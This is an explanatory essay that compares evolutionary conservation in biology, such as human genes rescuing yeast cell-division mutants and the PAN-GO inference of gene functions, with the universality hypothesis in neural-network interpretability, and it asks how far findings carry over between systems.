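# Evolutionary conservation across species and universality across neural networks: how far findings carry over, and what that does to the pace of understanding

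## Two reasons a finding in one system can hold in another

Biologists can learn about human cells by experimenting on yeast, flies and mice because these species and ours inherited much of their cellular machinery from common ancestors, and many of the inherited parts have changed little since. Biologists call this evolutionary conservation. Some researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots, hope for something similar, which is that separately trained networks end up with the same internal parts. They call this universality. It would matter most in mechanistic interpretability, which examines the inside of a network to work out how it computes its outputs. This work is slow and developers keep releasing new networks, so much depends on whether a result about one network also holds for the next.

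In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) imagine a world in which every species had cells with a completely different set of proteins and organelles (the working compartments of a cell). They ask whether anyone there would study cells in general, or whether biologists would keep to a few species that they had special reason to care about. Similarly, if every animal had a completely unrelated body plan, it is hard to see who would seriously study the anatomy of anything beyond humans and a couple of domestic animals.

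### The universality hypothesis in 2020

The essay took its form from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, while his idea that cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim worth stating even at that risk, and offered three of their own:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
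2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Claim 3 is the universality hypothesis. To see what it asserts, one needs some vocabulary.

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. A layer's activations are the values its neurons take on for a given input. A layer of 500 neurons yields 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons.

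A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction of this kind. Curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at a given orientation, were a leading example in 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept and that raising or suppressing it change what the model does. A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, the image classifier from which Olah and colleagues took their examples, one neuron detects cars by combining earlier features for wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and car windows at the top.

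Single neurons often make poor features. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no common element that would explain the grouping. A popular explanation is that networks pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so that each neuron serves several purposes. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. The usual tool for pulling the features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D is the dictionary of directions, and z records how strongly each entry is present. Most of the numbers in z are zero. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

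‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary normally has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to work out what it represents.

Training also involves chance. A number called the seed fixes a network's random starting weights and the other random choices of the run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Two networks that differ only in seed are therefore about as similar as separately trained networks can be, and a finding that doesn't carry over from one to the other is unlikely to carry over to less similar networks. Training an SAE also involves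 a seed, and Barez and colleagues list the instability of features across seeds among the known failings of SAEs, which adds some variation that doesn't come from the networks being studied.

The evidence for universality in 2020 was thin, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged in their essay. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that pick out edges. Earlier studies had also found highly correlated neurons in different networks. Olah and colleagues did not think correlation settled the question, because a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs despite being importantly different features. A proper demonstration, they wrote, would characterise several features in detail, then show that those features, and not just correlated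 ones, form in many models and are connected by the same pattern of weights in each. They had not done this, and they called their own evidence "anecdotal". They had noticed a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several architectures and in networks trained on two different image collections. From this they suspected that the hypothesis was true, but they left open whether such features were the rule or the exception.

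They wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in model after model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year. The truth might also lie in between, with some lessons transferring and others having to be learned from scratch. Circuits research could continue in all three cases, but if universality was mostly false, it would resemble a set of case studies more than a general science. Six years later, Barez and colleagues describe something like the middle case, with universality holding in some settings and failing in others.

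### Descent and convergence

A finding in one species can hold in another because the two share an ancestor. Similarity inherited from a common ancestor is called homology. In *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, McCune and Schimenti (2012) give homology as the reason that results from model organisms have any generality. Model organisms are species that biologists study because they are easy to experiment on and are expected to be informative about other species. Biologists can also use homology to judge how far a result should carry over. To the extent that mechanisms of gene regulation are conserved across eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), work on them in fruit flies applies to the whole group. Only vertebrates have livers, so a study of liver function needs a vertebrate. For aspects of the liver that have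 changed a good deal during vertebrate evolution, a mammal or a primate may be the most informative choice.

Biologists classify related genes by how they separated. Orthologs separated when one species split into two, and paralogs separated when a gene was duplicated. Langschied, Bordin and colleagues (2024), in *Quest for Orthologs in the Era of Biodiversity Genomics*, illustrate the difference with a gene that duplicated before the human and mouse lineages split, leaving copies X and Y in both. Human Y and mouse Y are orthologs. Human X and mouse Y are paralogs, and they are more distantly related because they separated at the earlier duplication. If X duplicates again in the human lineage only, mouse X has two human orthologs, and a biologist who knows what the mouse gene does must work out which of the two human genes does the same. Orthologs often have the same or a similar function,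 so biologists use them to transfer labels for gene function from one species to another. Common ancestry makes a shared function likely but does not guarantee it.

Species can also come to resemble each other through convergence, in which similar traits evolve independently because similar pressures favour similar solutions. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hummingbird and Hawkmoth Wing Shape*, test whether the demands of flight explain why hummingbirds and hawkmoths independently evolved similar wing outlines.

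Any resemblance between separately trained networks is of this convergent kind. Engineers copy architectures and datasets between projects, but the weights, which hold what a network has learned, start from random numbers each time. (Models made from the same base model are an exception, because they inherit its weights.) When two separately trained networks contain the same curve detector, neither inherited it, so something in the data, the task or the architecture must have led training to the same result twice.

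In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note on his personal website, Olah (2021) likened universality to convergent evolution because in both, an optimisation process (training or evolution) arrives at the same result several times independently. He attached caveats that later uses of the analogy tend to drop. Popular examples of convergent evolution, such as flight or the echolocation of bats and dolphins, are capabilities, whereas universality of features concerns internal properties. A closer parallel would be two organisms that independently came to use the same chemical. Universality of circuits is the more specific claim that training finds the same "code" for an internal job, which Olah compared to the same mutation arising repeatedly. He also called the analogies speculative, described his view of biology as a lay person's, and said he might not stand by the note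 on further thought.

These caveats matter because some kinds of convergence are more surprising than others. There are few ways to fly but many ways to build a wing, so it is much less surprising for separate lineages to evolve flight than to evolve the same bone structure. Olah similarly argued that it is no great surprise when neural networks converge on the same capabilities. The universality hypothesis is interesting because it claims that their internal structure converges too.

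Descent and convergence also support different inferences. A biologist with a family tree can predict that an unexamined species carries a certain gene because its relatives on both sides carry it. Convergence provides no such tree, so to extend a finding to a new network, a researcher has to know which pressures produced the feature and whether the new network is under the same ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the conditions under which to expect learners to converge on the same concepts: similar data, selection pressures and aims, and a fairly small range of workable solutions. Even then, the result may depend on an earlier accident. Sharks and dolphins converged on one body shape, but that shape depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no backbone, look nothing like sharks.

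The essay adds that convergence can be real but fragile. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to such a photograph can make a classifier confidently label it a toaster, while a person still sees an apple. The essay reports that classifiers whose training includes the same image at several resolutions have concepts much closer to human ones, so the agreement depends partly on a design choice.

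*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)* collects reports of similar representations in networks with different random starting points, widths, architectures, training datasets and objectives, and even between vision models and language models. The similarity grows as models get larger and better. The paper raises the possibility that the structure inside trained networks mainly reflects structure in the data, in which case people who study networks may ultimately be studying the data and whatever generated that data. Other researchers have found networks that solve the same task in different ways. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality (2025)*, these findings conflict less than they seem to, because they differ drastically in scope and in how equivalence is defined.

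### Levels of description

McCune and Schimenti insist that a statement of homology specify both the trait and the group of species, and wings show why. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs of tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates, because both animals inherited forelimbs from a common ancestor, but they are not homologous as wings, because that ancestor did not fly. Among bats alone, wings do seem to be homologous as wings. *Comparative single-cell analyses reveal evolutionary repurposing of a conserved gene programme* notes that the oldest known bat fossil already has wings, which suggests that the last common ancestor of all bats could fly. As the title indicates, bats build their wings by putting an old, widely shared gene programme to a new use, so homology can also be assessed at the level of genes.

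So whether a bat's wing and a bird's wing are the same thing depends on which feature we compare. What an anatomist learns about the bones of one should help with the other, because both animals inherited those bones from a common ancestor. Some of what an engineer learns about lift will also carry over, because the same physics applies to both wings. Findings about how the flight surface grows are less likely to carry over, since bats stretch skin between their fingers and birds grow feathers.

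Two lineages can share a gene that helps build an organ without having inherited the organ itself from a common ancestor. The gene *Pax6* helps build the eyes of both vertebrates and cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives), and it is older than their last common ancestor. That ancestor had no camera-type eye. The two lineages recruited the gene independently, and their eyes differ in detailed structure and development. A researcher who inferred from the homologous gene that the eyes were also homologous would be wrong.

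Interpretability researchers have begun to draw similar distinctions. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak version and less for the strong one. The evidence for strong universality comes largely from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. If only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one model may not generalise to others.

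Trott divides the question more finely, borrowing from neuroscientists who compare cell types across animals. Components in two models might correspond in function, in position within the network, in when they appear in training, in their relations to other components, or in the region of weight or activation space they occupy. He treats shared function as the minimum for a correspondence. Position is a poor guide because the numbering of components within a layer is usually arbitrary. In his test on small language models that differed in seed and size, a simple type of component that attends to the preceding word appeared at about the same point in training in every model, but not reliably in the same layer.

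Biologists can establish that two genes are orthologs by comparing sequences and reconstructing a family tree, before they ask whether the genes do the same job. Separately trained networks have no comparable record, so the only evidence that two of their parts correspond is the resemblance that a researcher wants to explain.

### Methods, findings and predictions

People who say a result "transfers" may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that a method carries over. SAEs, for instance, can be useful on a new model even if every entry in the new dictionary differs from those in the old one. A stronger claim is that a specific finding carries over, so that the human gene does what the yeast gene does, or a second network contains a circuit found in the first. The strongest is that researchers can use the effect of a change in one system to predict the effect of the same change in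 another.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* treats whether methods transfer and whether conclusions transfer as separate, unsettled questions. The vast majority of work has covered three families of models, one for images and two for text. Most of it studies transformers, so it does not show whether its findings are specific to that architecture or hold for neural networks in general.

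Even when a finding carries over to another system, an intervention based on it may not. Barez and colleagues warn that locating a mechanism correctly does not ensure control over the behaviour it produces, and that an intervention which steers one model may do nothing useful in another. Medicine has long faced the same problem, since a mouse may share the organ, the pathway and the gene with a human patient and still respond differently to a drug.

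Findings might not need to transfer if methods transferred well enough. Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon map the circuits of each new model from scratch, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of how those maps resemble one another and where they differ. His reply is fair, but if methods took little enough time and labour, a field could still progress quickly with little universality, with its researchers repeating the same work for each system.

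Three questions therefore apply to every case, in yeast or in language models: what carried over, across what distance, and how was it checked? In biology, distance means how long ago two species last shared an ancestor. For networks it is a cruder count of what differs between them, starting with the seed, then size, training data, architecture and task. The checks also differ in strength. Observing that two parts respond to the same inputs is easy, but it can mislead badly, as the fur-texture detector shows. A better test is to use a part from one system in the other, or to predict what an intervention will do before making it, because a superficial resemblance is much less likely to pass.

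## Yeast cell-division genes and their human counterparts

In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse put human DNA into yeast cells that could no longer divide, and some of the cells began dividing again. Yeast and humans last shared an ancestor between 1 and 1.5 billion years ago. The experiment used a kind of yeast mutant that biologists had been collecting since 1970. Other groups have since tested hundreds of human genes in yeast in much the same way.

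### How two yeasts led to one gene

A dividing cell copies its DNA in S phase and then separates the copies in mitosis. The gap before S phase is called G1, and the gap before mitosis is called G2.

In the early 1970s Lee Hartwell looked for the genes needed for this cycle in budding yeast, the single-celled fungus that bakers and brewers use. He collected temperature-sensitive mutants, which grow normally when cool but fail when warm because one of their proteins stops working. Budding yeast reproduces by growing a bud, whose size shows how far the cell is through the cycle, so Hartwell could see where each mutant stopped. Cells with a faulty *CDC28* gene stopped in G1, with no bud.

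In *Fission yeast cell cycle mutants and the logic of eukaryotic cell cycle control*, Nurse (2020) recalls reading Hartwell's 1970 and 1973 papers as a graduate student. He decided to try the same approach in fission yeast, a rod-shaped distant relative of Hartwell's yeast that splits in the middle. Mutants that could not divide kept growing and became very long. In a memoir, Nurse (2017) says that only about one in ten thousand treated cells was such a mutant, so defining 30 genes took most of a year.

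A gene can be necessary for cell division without controlling when the cell divides. Nurse found a way to tell the difference by accident, when he noticed a mutant that divided while still small. He reasoned that a step that normally limits the rate of division must have sped up. He named such mutants *wee*, the Scottish word for small, and collected 50 of them. Forty-nine had faults in the same gene. The other had a fault in a second gene, which another year of mapping showed was *cdc2*, one of the 30 genes he had already identified. Cells without working *cdc2* could not enter mitosis, and cells with an overactive version entered it too early. Nurse and Pierre Thuriaux published this in 1980.

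A year later Nurse reported that cells also need *cdc2* in G1, before they copy their DNA. The evidence came from a control experiment that repeatedly gave an unexpected result. Yeast cells can mate only before they commit to a round of division, so cells stuck in G2 should not have mated, yet about a quarter of the *cdc2* mutants did.

To isolate the gene, Nurse put cell-cycle research aside for a while and developed methods for inserting DNA into fission yeast. In 1982 he and his colleagues isolated *cdc2* by complementation, in which an inserted gene makes up for one that doesn't work. They gave *cdc2* mutants fragments of normal fission-yeast DNA and looked for one that let the mutants grow when warm. They then repeated the search with budding-yeast DNA and found a fragment that also worked. It contained *CDC28*, one of only four cell-cycle genes isolated from budding yeast by then.

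This was a surprise, because biologists thought *CDC28* acted only in G1. Uzbekov and Prigent (2022), in *A Journey through Time on the Discovery of Cell Cycle Regulation*, explain the mismatch by the different lengths of G1 and G2 in the two yeasts. Budding yeast has a long G1 and a short G2, and fission yeast the reverse. In a culture with cells at every stage, most budding-yeast cells will be in G1 when the gene fails and most fission-yeast cells will be in G2, so the same fault shows up at different points in the cycle. The gene names are also misleading. Budding yeast has its own *cdc2*, but according to *Cell Cycle Regulation by Heat Shock Transcription Factors* it encodes part of an enzyme that copies DNA.

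### The 1987 experiment

By 1986 researchers had shown that *CDC28* and *cdc2* both encode a protein kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins and so changes what they do. Lee first looked for human DNA that resembled the yeast gene. The trouble, as Nurse (2001) explains in *Cyclin Dependent Kinases and Cell Cycle Control*, his Nobel lecture, is that humans have at least 500 protein kinases. Resemblance alone could not show which of them was the counterpart of *cdc2*, so Lee searched by function instead:

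1. She started with fission yeast whose Cdc2 protein fails at high temperature. When warm, these cells grow long and do not divide.
2. She added a library of human cDNA, which is DNA copied from the messages that human cells make when they use their genes. Small rings of DNA called plasmids carried the human sequences into the yeast. By luck, fission yeast could read this particular library.
3. She raised the temperature, so that only cells with a substitute for Cdc2 could multiply. After many dishes, she had a growing colony.
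4. She and Nurse then tried to explain the colony away. It might have been a contaminant, or a mutant whose own *cdc2* had recovered, or the plasmid might have picked up a yeast gene. These checks took about a month.
5. Finally they sequenced the human DNA. The protein it encodes matches yeast Cdc2 at 63% of its amino acids and differs in length by only one.

Cells that lost the plasmid stopped dividing and grew long again, which confirmed that they depended on the human gene. Biologists now call this gene *CDK1*.

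The test was demanding because the human protein had to work with yeast proteins instead of human ones. The test could also distinguish the right kinase from similar ones. Uzbekov and Prigent describe how laboratories searching for *cdc2* in other species in the late 1980s found related kinases that could not rescue the mutant. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, concluded that elements of the control mechanism were likely to be conserved between yeast and humans. *Efforts to make and apply humanized yeast* (Laurent, Young and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier exchange, in 1985, in which researchers used a human *RAS* gene to rescue yeast that lacked its own *RAS* genes.

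### The same molecule from frog eggs

Biochemists were approaching the same kinase through work on frog eggs. In 1971 Yoshio Masui and Clement Markert injected immature frog eggs with material from mature ones, and the immature eggs matured. They attributed this to a "maturation promoting factor", or MPF, which later work found in any frog egg undergoing division. *Models in biology* (Tyson and Novák, 2015) calls purifying MPF particularly difficult, and the work took until 1988.

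The purified material contained two proteins. An antibody against yeast Cdc2 also bound the smaller one, and a yeast protein known to bind Cdc2 bound the same kinase in frog-egg extract. The larger one was a cyclin. Tim Hunt had discovered cyclins, which build up before each cell division and then disappear, in sea-urchin eggs in 1982. The kinase is inactive until a cyclin binds to it, so it is called a cyclin-dependent kinase, or CDK. Hartwell, Hunt and Nurse shared the Nobel Prize in 2001.

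Both routes took 17 years, from 1970 to 1987 in yeast and from 1971 to 1988 in frogs. The frog work relied on the yeast work at the end, when researchers used tools from yeast to identify the frog protein. In his lecture Nurse says that biologists should have expected the mechanism to be universal, because they already knew that many biochemical pathways were conserved. He suspects they didn't because dividing cells look so different in yeasts, plants and animals.

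The result did not carry over in every detail. In fission yeast, one kinase controls the start of both DNA copying and mitosis, so Nurse's group speculated that the human gene did both jobs too. However, mouse cells with a temperature-sensitive version of the kinase stopped only in G2. By the early 1990s biologists had worked out that in human cells CDK1 controls entry into mitosis, while a related kinase, CDK2, controls the start of DNA copying. The human protein's ability to do both jobs in yeast was therefore a poor guide to its role in human cells.

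### Testing hundreds of human genes

*CDK1* might have been an unusually easy case. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology* (Vanderwaeren, Dok and colleagues, 2022) puts the average match between yeast and human proteins at 32% of amino acids, about half the figure for Cdc2. To find out how often a human gene can replace its yeast counterpart, researchers had to test many genes under the same conditions and count the failures too.

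A group at the University of Texas at Austin, including Aashiq Kachroo, published the first large test in budding yeast in 2015. It covered only essential genes, which yeast needs to grow in ordinary laboratory conditions, that have a single human ortholog. Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) extended the test to essential yeast genes that have several human counterparts because of gene duplication, in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence*.

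The 2020 study used two kinds of yeast. One was a temperature-sensitive mutant like Lee's. In the other, one of the gene's two copies had been deleted. When this second kind forms spores, half inherit only the deletion and can grow only if the human gene makes up for it. Control cells received an empty plasmid, and the researchers discarded any test in which the controls did not give the expected result. To check that a plasmid could rescue these strains at all, they also used one to supply yeast's own gene, and 41 of 42 strains recovered.

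| Genes counted | Number | Replaceable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential yeast genes with one human ortholog, tested | 424 | 47% | Laurent and colleagues |
| Essential yeast genes with several human orthologs, tested | 130 | 52 (40%), by at least one | Laurent and colleagues |
| Human genes in those larger families, tested | 308 | 74 (24%) | Laurent and colleagues |
| Essential yeast genes in both projects together | 603 | 248 (41%) | Laurent and colleagues |

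The share of replaceable genes depends on whether one counts yeast genes or human genes. A yeast gene with several human orthologs is almost as likely to have a working substitute as a yeast gene with one, but most of the human genes in such families cannot replace it. Of the 52 families with at least one human gene that worked, 34 also had at least one that failed.

*Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* (Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues, 2022) gives totals that include other laboratories' results. Of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, 2,146 have human orthologs, and 702 of these are essential in yeast. Researchers have found human replacements for 386 essential yeast genes. That is 55% of 702, but it pools published successes from different kinds of experiment, so it is not a success rate. The 41% above is a better estimate of how often an attempted swap works.

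The other 1,444 shared genes are harder to test this way because yeast survives without them. Most human genes can't be tested this way at all, because only 3,942 of about 20,000 have a yeast ortholog. By 2022, researchers had confirmed 718 human genes as working replacements.

### What predicts a successful swap

To test whether a swap is more likely to work when the two proteins are more similar, the researchers compared similarity with many other properties. They scored each property by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen replaceable gene ranks higher on the property than a randomly chosen gene that is not replaceable. The score is 0.5 for a property that predicts no better than chance and 1 for a perfect predictor.

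Among yeast genes with a single human ortholog, the best predictor of whether the human gene could replace the yeast one was what Kachroo and colleagues call genetic modularity, meaning that genes in the same pathway or protein complex were mostly replaceable or irreplaceable together. How actively the cell transcribes the gene came second, and sequence similarity third. Of the 19 genes tested in the pathway that makes sterols (cholesterol-like molecules), 17 were replaceable. So were most parts of the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins, but hardly any parts of the complex that marks where DNA copying begins. The pattern also held when the group replaced yeast genes with bacterial ones.

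A likely reason is that proteins that work together evolve together. If one changes shape, its partners may adapt to it, so after a billion years a human protein may no longer fit its partners' yeast versions, even though it does the same job. The human proteasome gene *PSMB7* fails in yeast, but changing a single amino acid makes it work. Some groups of genes can be transferred together. Researchers have replaced yeast's core histones, the proteins that package DNA, with human ones. Kachroo and colleagues hypothesize that other groups might also work if transferred whole, even where their members fail one by one.

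For families with several human genes, other properties mattered more. When a family had two human orthologs, the better candidate was usually the one that had changed less since the duplication and is active in more human tissues. In larger families, it was the one that had kept its original interactions and location in the cell.

A failed swap is weak evidence that a gene's function has changed. Even the experimental set-up can cause the failure. The human gene *UROS* is toxic to yeast when a foreign control sequence drives it, but works under yeast's own controls. The result also depends on the yeast species. The human DNA-copying protein PCNA can replace its counterpart in fission yeast but not in budding yeast.

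### What a rescued cell leaves open

Once a human gene works in yeast, researchers can use the yeast to test mutations found in patients. They put thousands of variants of the gene into a mixed culture, switch off the yeast gene, and sequence the survivors to see which variants have become rarer. Kachroo and colleagues report that such tests often detect more harmful variants than computer predictions. But the tests can miss variants that make a protein too active. In one test of the human enzyme cystathionine beta-synthase, overactive variants were classified as normal because the yeast grew well.

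A rescued yeast cell shows that the human protein can still do its basic job, but not what that job contributes in a human body, which has tissues and organs that yeast lacks. Kachroo and colleagues give the example of conserved genes that help build yeast's cell wall. Humans have no cell walls, and we can infer very little from what these genes do in yeast about how their human counterparts help form blood vessels. The genes may well do the same things at the molecular level, but they serve a different purpose in each lineage.

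Biologists can still make use of such cases. Two traits in different species are called phenologs, short for orthologous phenotypes, if the sets of genes they depend on overlap more than chance would explain, even if the traits look different. One pair, which Laurent and colleagues describe in their 2015 review, links the growth of blood vessels in mammals to yeast's response to lovastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Researchers searched earlier drug screens in yeast for compounds that interacted with the relevant genes and found thiabendazole, an approved antifungal drug. It disrupts blood vessels, which makes it a possible treatment for tumours, and a later study used humanized yeast to find the human protein it acts on. Researchers needed to know which genes affect blood vessels in mammals to find the match, so they could not have found it by studying yeast alone.

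## Human gene functions inferred from other species

Most human genes have no counterpart in yeast, so biologists cannot study them with complementation tests there. *Quest for Orthologs in the era of Data Deluge and AI*, a meeting report, points out that running a full set of experiments on every gene in every organism is infeasible. Biologists therefore rely on existing experiments on related genes in any species. The Gene Ontology project (GO) collects the results, and in 2025 it published an attempt to infer the functions of all human protein-coding genes from them.

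### How the Gene Ontology records a function

GO consists of a standard vocabulary and a database that uses it. Each entry in the vocabulary is called a term. An annotation links one gene to one term and records the evidence for the link. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, describe three kinds of term:

- **Molecular function** terms describe what a protein does by itself, such as binding DNA to control other genes.
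- **Cellular component** terms describe where it does this, such as the mitochondrion.
- **Biological process** terms describe the larger job it contributes to, such as copying DNA.

Terms range from general to specific. A gene with the term "thyroid hormone receptor activity" also has the more general terms above it, including "signaling receptor activity". In July 2025 the vocabulary had 39,906 terms, and the database held about 1.1 million annotations based on experiments, which specialist curators had extracted from more than 185,000 papers.

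In *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025) started from 713,330 experimental annotations, 79% of which were for non-human genes. They used a method called PAN-GO (phylogenetic annotation using Gene Ontology) to apply the annotations to humans.

### From a family tree to a human gene

PAN-GO takes one family of related genes at a time. For each family, a curator works through these steps:

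1. Start with a family tree, which software has built by comparing protein sequences from 142 organisms. The tree shows where species split and where genes duplicated.
2. Place every experimental annotation on the gene it belongs to, at the tips of the tree.
3. Pick the most informative terms and leave out those that repeat one another or describe side effects. On average, curators kept 24% of the available molecular functions, 28% of the cellular components and 13% of the biological processes.
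4. Decide on which branch each function first appeared and whether any later branch lost it. Every appearance needs experimental evidence from at least one living descendant. Evidence for a loss can be an experiment in which the function was absent, or a protein sequence without the amino acids that the function requires. Where a duplicated gene has changed quickly and little is known about it, curators may enter a loss as a precaution.
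5. Pass each function down the tree to every descendant, except where a branch has lost it.

The human gene *ATG7* is an example. It belongs to a family of ten human genes whose enzymes activate small proteins, such as ubiquitin, which the cell then attaches to other proteins as tags. PAN-GO lists *ATG7* as activating two of these small proteins, Atg8 and Atg12, based entirely on evidence from other species. The evidence for Atg8 comes from experiments in mice and budding yeast.

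In the tree, the human, mouse and yeast genes all descend from one *ATG7*-like gene older than the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. If the mouse and yeast enzymes both activate Atg8, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor's enzyme did too. The human gene should then have inherited this activity unless the human lineage lost it, and the curators found no sign of a loss.

The tree also shows which functions not to transfer. The ancestor of the whole family had sulfotransferase activity, which the human gene *MOCS3* still has. In the model, the branch leading to *ATG7* lost that activity and gained the two new ones. Biologists who analysed the first drafts of the human genome in 2001 gave each family a single function that fitted all its members. That approach assigns no function to this family because its members do such different things.

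Feuermann and colleagues could compare part of their model with an independent study of three other human genes in the family. The two accounts agree that the ancestral enzyme worked on ubiquitin, that the duplication leading to *UBA6* came before the one leading to *UBA7*, and that *UBA7* later switched to another small protein.

### How much comes from other species

The finished set drew on 6,333 family trees and contains 68,667 annotations. They cover 17,079 of 20,851 human protein-coding genes, or 82%.

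| Evidence for the annotation | Number | Share of all annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on the human gene itself | 25,997 | 38% |
| Inferred from related genes | 42,670 | 62% |
| Inferred from model organisms alone (included in the row above) | 21,098 | 31% |

There are thus about 1.6 inferred annotations for each one with direct human evidence. Feuermann and colleagues write "nearly 1.8", which does not match their counts. Except for those in the last row, the inferred annotations are also based on experiments on human paralogs, usually together with evidence from model organisms.

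Mouse data support about 60% of the annotations, and data from the bacterium *E. coli*, whose lineage separated from ours about 4 billion years ago, support about 3%. These percentages overlap because one annotation can rest on experiments in several species. The mouse figure doesn't measure how well mice predict human disease.

Very distant species can be informative because many human gene functions are very old. In the PAN-GO models, more than half of human protein-coding genes have at least one function that evolved in single-celled ancestors, before the first animals. Over a third have not changed in overall function since then.

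### How reliable the inferences are

Feuermann and colleagues estimate the reliability of PAN-GO's new annotations, meaning those missing from the experimental record for human genes, at 90 to 97%. No complete list of true gene functions exists to check them against. Instead, the researchers took the PAN-GO annotations of October 2019 and looked at what had happened to them by March 2022. They used an existing formula:

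reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected + removed)

Later experiments on the human genes confirmed 2,354 PAN-GO annotations by supporting the same term or a more specific one. Only 54 of the 11,102 new experimental annotations reported that a gene lacked a function, and three of those contradicted PAN-GO. The researchers reviewed all three and upheld none, so no PAN-GO annotation was rejected.

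Curators had also removed 4,809 PAN-GO annotations, mostly because a more informative one made them redundant. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 500 to find out how many had been mistakes. Seven were wrong and another 20 were uncertain, which scales up to about 67 wrong annotations among all 4,809, or 260 if the uncertain ones are counted. The reliability is therefore between 90% (2,354 / (2,354 + 260)) and 97% (2,354 / (2,354 + 67)).

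This does not establish that 90 to 97% of all the inferred functions are correct. The genes in the comparison had 21,145 PAN-GO annotations, and later experiments confirmed only about one in nine. New experiments had not addressed most of the rest. A wrong annotation lowers the score only if someone reports the error, and researchers rarely report that a gene lacks a function. Feuermann and colleagues acknowledge that they will underestimate the error rate because there are so few negative results.

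PAN-GO mistakenly gave *CPT1C* the same function as its two closest human paralogs, which encode enzymes that attach a fatty acid to a carrier molecule in mitochondria. The *CPT1C* protein works in a different part of the cell and removes fatty acids from proteins. Wrongly assuming that a function survived an ancient duplication was one of the most common errors that reviewers found.

### Do orthologs keep their functions better than paralogs?

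Biologists have long expected gene duplication to lead to differences in function, because one copy can keep doing the original job while the other changes. Orthologs should therefore be more alike in function than paralogs, an idea known as the ortholog conjecture. Many programs that copy annotations from one species to another depend on it, but nobody had tested it systematically before 2011.

In *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals* (2011), Nehrt, Clark and colleagues compared the experimental annotations of more than 8,900 human and mouse genes. They scored each pair of related genes by the overlap in their GO terms. Among pairs with very similar sequences, paralogs scored higher than orthologs. For biological processes, orthologs scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on average, whether their sequences were 51% or 99% identical. Two genes from the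 same species also tended to score higher than two from different species. They concluded that the evolution of a protein's function depends more on the cell in which the protein works than on its sequence.

The human and mouse versions of *MAP4K2*, for example, are 94% identical in sequence but scored only 5% for similarity of function. The human gene scored 82% for similarity of function with its human paralog *MAP4K3*.

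In *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity* (2012), Thomas, Wood and colleagues looked up the annotations behind these scores. Experiments had shown that both human proteins take part in a signalling pathway. The mouse gene had one direct annotation, from work on mutant mice, for helping to deliver small membrane packages within the cell. Apparently nobody had tested whether the mouse protein had a role in the signalling pathway. In GO, a missing annotation does not mean that a gene lacks the function, so the 5% reflected which experiments people had done. By the same method, the mouse thyroid hormone receptor scored as more similar to the mouse estrogen receptor than to the human thyroid hormone receptor, largely because the human gene had more specific annotations. Thomas and colleagues were defending their own project, and three of the five later worked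 on PAN-GO, but these examples show that the score can be badly misleading.

Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012), in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture*, tried to correct for such biases. They found that annotations for two paralogs in one species came from the same article about 40 times as often as annotations for two orthologs. Researchers who study two genes together tend to use the same experiments and words, which makes the genes look more alike. They therefore used only annotations from articles with no author in common, and adjusted for how similar random pairs of genes looked in each pair of species. After these corrections, orthologs were only modestly more similar than paralogs across 395,328 pairs of genes from 13 species. In a comparison of budding and fission yeast, orthologs with a single counterpart in the other species had an average similarity score of 0.36, against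 0.20 for other related pairs.

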